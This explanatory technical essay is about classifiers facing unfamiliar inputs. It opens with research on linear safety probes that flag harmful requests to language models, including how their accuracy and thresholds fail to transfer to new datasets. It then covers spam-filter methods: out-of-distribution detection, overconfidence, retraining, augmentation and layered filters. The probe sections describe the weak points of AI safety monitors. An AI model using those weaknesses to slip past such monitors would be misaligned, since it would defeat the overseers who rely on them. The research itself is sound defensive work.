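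Asking the model to classify the request before the probe is applied can also help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction to do this after each request and tested probes on datasets held out of training. The average AUROC rose by up to about 4 points, and the AUROC on HarmBench rose from 81% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

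A more direct remedy is to build training data in which wording does not reveal the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, found that an n-gram model could predict the labels of many public safety datasets from the words alone. They built six sets of minimal pairs, each with up to a million labelled examples. For the set on harmful requests, Claude rewrote requests from 31 sources and gave each a harmless twin. One request asks which printer can produce passable twenty pound notes at home, and its twin asks the same about stage money. When a word kept appearing on only one side of the pairs, later pairs used it on the other side.

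Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, including the 2026 families Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Probes performed better on larger models in every task. With a million training labels, the AUROC on pairs of true and false statements rose from 0.82 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.94 for the largest. This is good evidence that the models' internal numbers encode more than the presence of isolated trigger words. But the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, so the results don't show how well the probes would work on requests from an independent source.

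*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared probes from four language models with n-gram models on an unseen source, which Wang and colleagues had not done. The training data were 450 prompts from XSTest, which contains both harmless questions, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and harmful ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos tested first on types of XSTest prompt held out of training, and then on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench.

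| AUROC | Probes | Best n-gram model |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, held-out types of prompt | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench, unseen | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |

The probes beat the n-gram model on both tests, so they did not rely only on the evidence it uses. On OR-Bench, though, their lead ranged from 0.20 for the best probe down to 0.03 for the probe on Llama 3.1 8B, and a lead of 0.03 is within the margin of error. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are labelled harmless, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. This suggests that they respond to harmfulness, but also to alarming language.

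The thresholds transferred even less well than the rankings. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, but those thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a single threshold, so some of the harmful requests their probes missed may also have scored above most harmless ones.

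## What can be done about inputs a filter was not trained for?

Lookup tables and n-gram models can easily flag a message as new, but a neural network may give a new message the wrong label with high confidence. Detecting new messages is therefore only a partial solution. The evidence is better for remedies that don't depend on detection, such as retraining on recent mail.

### Signs that a message is new

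An exact-match table reports a miss for any message it has not stored, and a similarity table reports how close the nearest stored message is. For T4, the "complimentary gift" message, the closest match in the small corpus has a word overlap of 1/12. An n-gram model can report the share of a message's fragments that have no counts. Seven of T4's eight words are new to the model, compared with three of T3's five and none of T2's.

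A filter can classify a new message correctly. The first email from a Portuguese client might contain only unseen words and be harmless. A filter can also misclassify a message whose words all appeared in training. If a spammer adds "the meeting is at noon" to T2, naive Bayes delivers the message.

An unusually long code may be a more general sign that an input is unlike a model's training data, but some unfamiliar inputs have shorter codes than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a neural network that assigns a probability to any image, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits for each colour value in new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 bits in pictures of house numbers, which were absent from its training data. With 3,072 colour values per image, the house numbers' codes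 were about 3,300 bits shorter on average. Two other kinds of model also gave the house numbers higher probabilities, and therefore shorter codes.

One reason is that simple inputs tend to have short codes. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that models gave lower probabilities to more complex images. Correcting for complexity made the models effective detectors of unfamiliar images. The small corpus shows a similar effect. Under the smoothed spam model, "free free free free free" takes 14.7 bits, fewer than the 16.4 for S1, although it looks like nothing in the training data.

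Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that a model's most probable inputs may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which takes about 15 bits to encode. But most sequences the coin produces have about 90 heads and take about 47 bits. The researchers therefore flag inputs whose codes are unusually short as well as those whose codes are unusually long. This worked in several of the difficult cases with images, but it can't detect an unfamiliar input whose code has a normal length.

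### Confidence far from the training data

A network's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a network of ReLU units can become almost certain about inputs that are nothing like its training data. For two classes, the argument runs as follows:

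1. The network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the score for each class is a linear function of the input.
2. If we multiply an input by a growing number α, it eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. The gap between the two scores in that region is cα + d, where c and d are constants. Unless c is exactly zero, the gap grows without limit.
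4. The probability of the leading class is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a network classified it with 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. A filter that rejects low-confidence inputs would accept all of these scaled-up inputs.

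Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, avoid the problem. In these networks, each training example adds to the scores in proportion to e^(−γr²), where r is its distance from the input and γ is a constant. When an input is far from all the examples, these contributions vanish and every class gets the same probability, which is much like a similarity table returning no match.

Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to be unsure about noise images, which they altered to make the network as confident as possible. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10. But on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other things, confidence stayed at 76%. The method helped least with inputs that resemble the training data, which are what spammers try to send.

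The proof applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and text rarely can. But text classifiers can still be badly overconfident. When Shen and colleagues tested their detector of AI-generated text on unfamiliar subject areas, it gave 99.4% of the texts a probability below 5% or above 95%. Only 69% of these near-certain predictions were right.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

The best signal for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on how they differ from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two signals on 14 pairs of English datasets. The probability that a language model assigned to a text was better at detecting background shift, such as a change of genre, while the classifier's confidence was better at detecting semantic shift, such as texts from a new class. Both generally failed on challenge data, which researchers design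 to expose a model's weaknesses.

Newer methods use the network's internal numbers. One averages the embeddings of all the tokens in a text and measures how far the result is from the average for the training texts. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out in *AP-OOD* that averaging can hide what is unusual. Suppose familiar texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0). AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to give more weight.

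The researchers set each detector to accept 95% of familiar texts, then measured how many unfamiliar texts it accepted. For a network trained to summarise BBC news, the best earlier method accepted 27.8% of unfamiliar texts and AP-OOD accepted 4.7%. For a network that translates English into French, the rates were 77.1% and 70.4%. The first test was probably easier, because its unfamiliar texts included chat conversations and Reddit posts, which look very different from news.

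A network's confidence in its own output was a poor way to tell familiar texts from unfamiliar ones. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, its AUROC was 0.417, worse than guessing. Hofmann and colleagues mention earlier work in which networks trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A network's confidence in a stock sentence like that may well be high even when the input is unfamiliar.

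*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such failures have no easy fix. Uncertainty about which known label fits an input is different from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution. For a spam filter, however, the correct label matters more than whether the message comes from that distribution, so a new kind of message that the filter labels correctly needs no special treatment.

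### Measuring shift across many messages

Detecting a change in a whole week's mail should be easier than judging one message, because small differences add up. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) similarly compared samples of 1,000 requests that people had sent to OpenAI's chatbots. They used MAUVE, a measure based on embeddings that is close to 1 when two collections are alike. Random samples of the same requests scored 0.96.

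To see how much the shift mattered, they fine-tuned language models on requests and answers from one period, group of users or place. They then compared each model's answers with those of a copy fine-tuned on data that matched the test requests, using GPT-4o to judge which were better. The table shows averages over three models and 192 combinations of training and test data.

| Change between training and use | MAUVE | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won |
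|---|---|---|---|
| Later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss, which is the share of comparisons the mismatched model lost, not a fall in accuracy. MAUVE was a poor guide to the harm. By that measure, user groups differed slightly less than time periods did, yet changing the group did far more harm. One reason may be that the models compared over time shared some training periods. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly, so the matched model may have trained on near-copies of the test requests.

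Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each token, barely reflected the shifts. MAUVE needs no labels, so the operator of a spam filter could use it to detect when incoming messages differ from the training data, but it would not show how many messages the filter was getting wrong.

### Passing uncertain messages to a person

A filter can also abstain, which means leaving a message unlabelled. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, describes filters with an "unsure" category, and others that hold a doubtful message until more information arrives.

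When a filter should abstain and ask a person depends on how bad each outcome is. Suppose missing a spam message carries a penalty of 1, blocking a legitimate one carries a penalty of 10, and asking a person carries a penalty of 0.5. If the probability of spam is p, the average penalty is p for delivering the message and 10(1 − p) for blocking it. Asking a person therefore has the lowest average penalty when p is between 0.5 and 0.95.

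Asking a person to check the inputs a filter is unsure about works only if the filter's mistakes have middling scores. If Shen and colleagues had asked a person about every text that their detector scored between 5% and 95%, the person would have checked only about 60 of the 10,000 texts, and about 3,100 errors would have remained among the rest. People aren't perfect judges either. Cormack estimates that they disagree substantially about whether a message is spam in perhaps 3% of cases.

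### Setting the threshold on local mail

If new legitimate mail scores higher than old legitimate mail did, an organisation can raise the threshold until the filter flags few of its legitimate messages. This addresses the failed thresholds in the CyberCane tests and requires no retraining.

The main difficulty is getting enough labelled mail. Suppose an organisation collects 100 legitimate messages and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The expected false positive rate is about 1%, but there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the organisation needs about 300 messages. These calculations assume that the messages are a random sample of future mail, so the threshold can go out of date again if the mail changes. A new threshold also can't change how a classifier ranks messages, and the CyberCane classifiers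 missed about a third of the phishing even with the best thresholds for the new mail.

### Retraining on recent mail

Online retraining updates a filter as mail arrives. Tests at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) work this way, as did the tests in which Bratko and colleagues' compression filters performed very well. But the compression tests didn't include a filter without feedback, so they don't show how much retraining helped. Stronger evidence comes from a BERT classifier for Stack Exchange questions, which held up much better over a year with quarterly retraining than without it.

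Shen and colleagues measured the benefit of new labelled examples more directly. They trained a detector on academic writing to tell human, machine-written and mixed texts apart. Its accuracy on essays from an English exam was 72.7%, and rose to 91.5% after further training on labelled examples of such essays.

Training on only a handful of examples helped much less. In another test, the researchers prepared a detector for quick adaptation and then trained it on ten human-written and ten machine-written texts from each unfamiliar subject area. At a false positive rate of 1%, the adapted detector's average recall was 62.5%, compared with 58.8% for the original, and it did worse than the original in three of the ten areas. Combining the two detectors raised average recall to 69.0%, still well below the original detector's recall on familiar areas.

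The combination also leaves most of the overconfidence in place. It gives the original detector a weight of 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is that detector's estimate of the probability that a machine wrote the text. If p is 0.99, the weight is 0.98, and the combined estimate is at least 0.97 even if the adapted detector's estimate is 0.

Filters get less complete feedback from real users than they did in the TREC tests. Cormack notes that users look in the spam folder irregularly or never, and may report errors only if doing so is easy and seems worthwhile. A filter is therefore likely to receive more reports of missed spam than of blocked legitimate mail. If it treats every unreported message as correctly labelled, it will also train on its own errors as if they were correct. Spammers can also use feedback to corrupt a filter's training, as the poisoning attacks on SpamBayes showed.

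### Training on altered copies

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples with the same labels. Suppose a developer paraphrases S1 as "claim your complimentary gift now" and adds it to the spam in the small corpus. "Complimentary" and "gift" then each multiply the odds of spam by 1.8. T4's odds rise from 0.54 to 1.46, so naive Bayes now classifies it as spam.

There is evidence that augmentation helps with changes in both spelling and wording. RETVec learned from misspelled words, and Afane and colleagues improved word-count classifiers by adding rewritten phishing to their training data. But augmentation mainly helps with the kinds of change the developer thought to include. For example, adding misspellings doesn't address paraphrases, and a filter trained on paraphrased free offers is still unprepared for fake invoices.

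If a developer uses a language model to paraphrase only the spam in the training data, the filter can learn to treat that model's style as a sign of spam, so the legitimate mail needs paraphrases too. Altering an example must also not change its correct label. Paraphrasing with a language model usually leaves spam as spam, but it makes human-written text partly machine-written. A detector of AI-generated text would learn from false labels if those copies were still labeled "human".

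### Training across several sources

A developer with labelled mail from several sources can pool it and minimise the average error, which researchers call empirical risk minimisation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a method, IRM, that also uses the differences between sources by looking for features that have the same relationship to the label in every source.

In the earlier example with two sources, the core feature is right 90% of the time in both, so its best weight is the same in each. The surface cue is right 98% of the time in one source and 50% in the other, so its best weight differs between them, and IRM should reject it.

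Let Φ be the part of the network that extracts features, w the final weights, and Rₑ the error on source e. IRM tries to

minimise Σ Rₑ(Φ, w), where w must also be the best choice of final weights for each source separately

This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice training adds a penalty that grows with how much a small change in w would change the error on each source.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM often fails. In a model where the features combine linearly, it finds the right classifier only if there are more sources than unreliable cues, and real mail has far more cues than a developer is likely to have sources. For example, suppose there are two sources and two cues. Cue A is right 98% of the time in the first source and 95% in the second, while cue B is right 95% of the time in the first and 98% in the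 second. The number of cues that point to spam has the same relationship to the label in both sources, so IRM accepts it as a feature. This count predicts the label 96.5% of the time (guessing when the cues disagree), more often than the core feature does, but it becomes useless if a spammer changes both cues.

The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some classifiers almost satisfy IRM's requirements and look nearly perfect on the training sources, yet behave like an ordinary classifier on sources that are different enough. If the cues reverse, such a classifier gets almost everything wrong. The proof does not show that training would produce such a classifier.

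Experiments have also been discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared plain training on pooled data with eight kinds of alternative, including IRM, on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks, each time holding out one source for testing. Plain training matched or beat the alternatives. On four datasets it also beat the best published results, by 0.8 to 2.0 percentage points, though part of that gain may come from larger networks than those in earlier work.

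Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without data from the new source. Researchers who tune a method on the test source make it look better than it would be in practice. Developers of spam filters also have to choose settings without data from the new source, because they do not yet have next year's mail.

Later results are similar, with one exception. For five of the datasets, *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists average accuracies of 63.3% for plain training, 61.6% for IRM and 63.6% for another method, MLDG. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a harder test, in which a cue's correlation with the label apparently reversed in the held-out source. Plain training was 21.1% accurate and IRM 21.5%, even though IRM was meant for this kind of problem.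 The paper's own method reached 59.9%, and was about as accurate as the others on the two sources where the correlation did not reverse.

These tests used images, so they are weak evidence about email. Adding training sources can help even without a special method. In the CyberCane tests, training on legitimate mail from a broader source greatly reduced false positives. But Shen and colleagues trained a detector on several pooled text collections, and it still did far worse on a collection left out of training than a detector trained on that collection did.

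### The cost of an update

If a user reports T4 as spam, a lookup table can store it immediately, and only the labels of messages close to T4 change.

Updating an n-gram model is almost as quick, but it also changes how other messages are scored. If naive Bayes adds T4's words to its spam counts, T4's odds of being spam rise from 0.54 to about 32. The spam class now has more words in total, so each old word makes up a smaller share of it. T3's odds therefore fall from 1.8 to 1.06, and the filter only just catches it. In a collection of millions of words, one message would make hardly any difference.

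Updating a neural network is slower, and the effects are harder to predict. The same weights affect the label of every message, so a correction for T4 can change the labels of unrelated mail, and the developer has to test the network again. Seegmiller and Preum's experiments with 81 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters took about 1,200 hours on one graphics processor, or about 15 hours per model, including generating and comparing answers. A small spam classifier would take much less time. Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation and leaves the network's features unchanged. Cormack notes that developers commonly update computationally demanding classifiers in periodic batches instead of after every message.

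### Layered filters

Working filters can combine these methods so that cheap ones handle the easy messages. Ouyang, Ray and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Email Spam Detection Through Network Characteristics*, studied a filter with four layers:

1. A blacklist, which is a lookup table of internet addresses known to send spam.
2. A classifier that uses the first data packet of the connection, for example to estimate the sender's distance.
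3. A classifier that uses the rest of the connection, such as its speed and delays.
4. A filter that uses the content of the message.

Each layer uses more information than the one before and needs more computing resources. A layer rejects a message if its confidence that the message is spam is high enough, and otherwise passes it to the next layer. In a variant, a layer can also deliver messages that it classifies as legitimate with high confidence.

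The researchers used mail sent to one research institute between 2009 and 2011. In May 2009 the blacklist stopped about 165,000 of 238,000 incoming messages before they reached the later layers. The layered design generally stayed accurate over long periods, and later layers could sometimes make up for weak earlier ones. But major changes in the network sharply affected detection, and the computing time saved depended on how efficient the content filter was.

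The content layer can combine a table of known spam, an n-gram model and a neural network. The table catches copies as soon as someone reports the original. The n-gram model quickly learns new words and respellings from reports, and the network can catch offers worded in ways that nobody has reported yet. Running the network only on messages that the other two leave undecided saves time, which matters most if the network is a large language model.

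Suppose a lookup table, an n-gram model and a neural network miss 40%, 30% and 20% of spam, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can block a message, together they miss only 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 2.4%. But their false positives add up. If each wrongly blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, together they wrongly block about 1.5%, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would on its own. In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a spammer who rewrites a message from scratch can get past both the table and the n-gram model.
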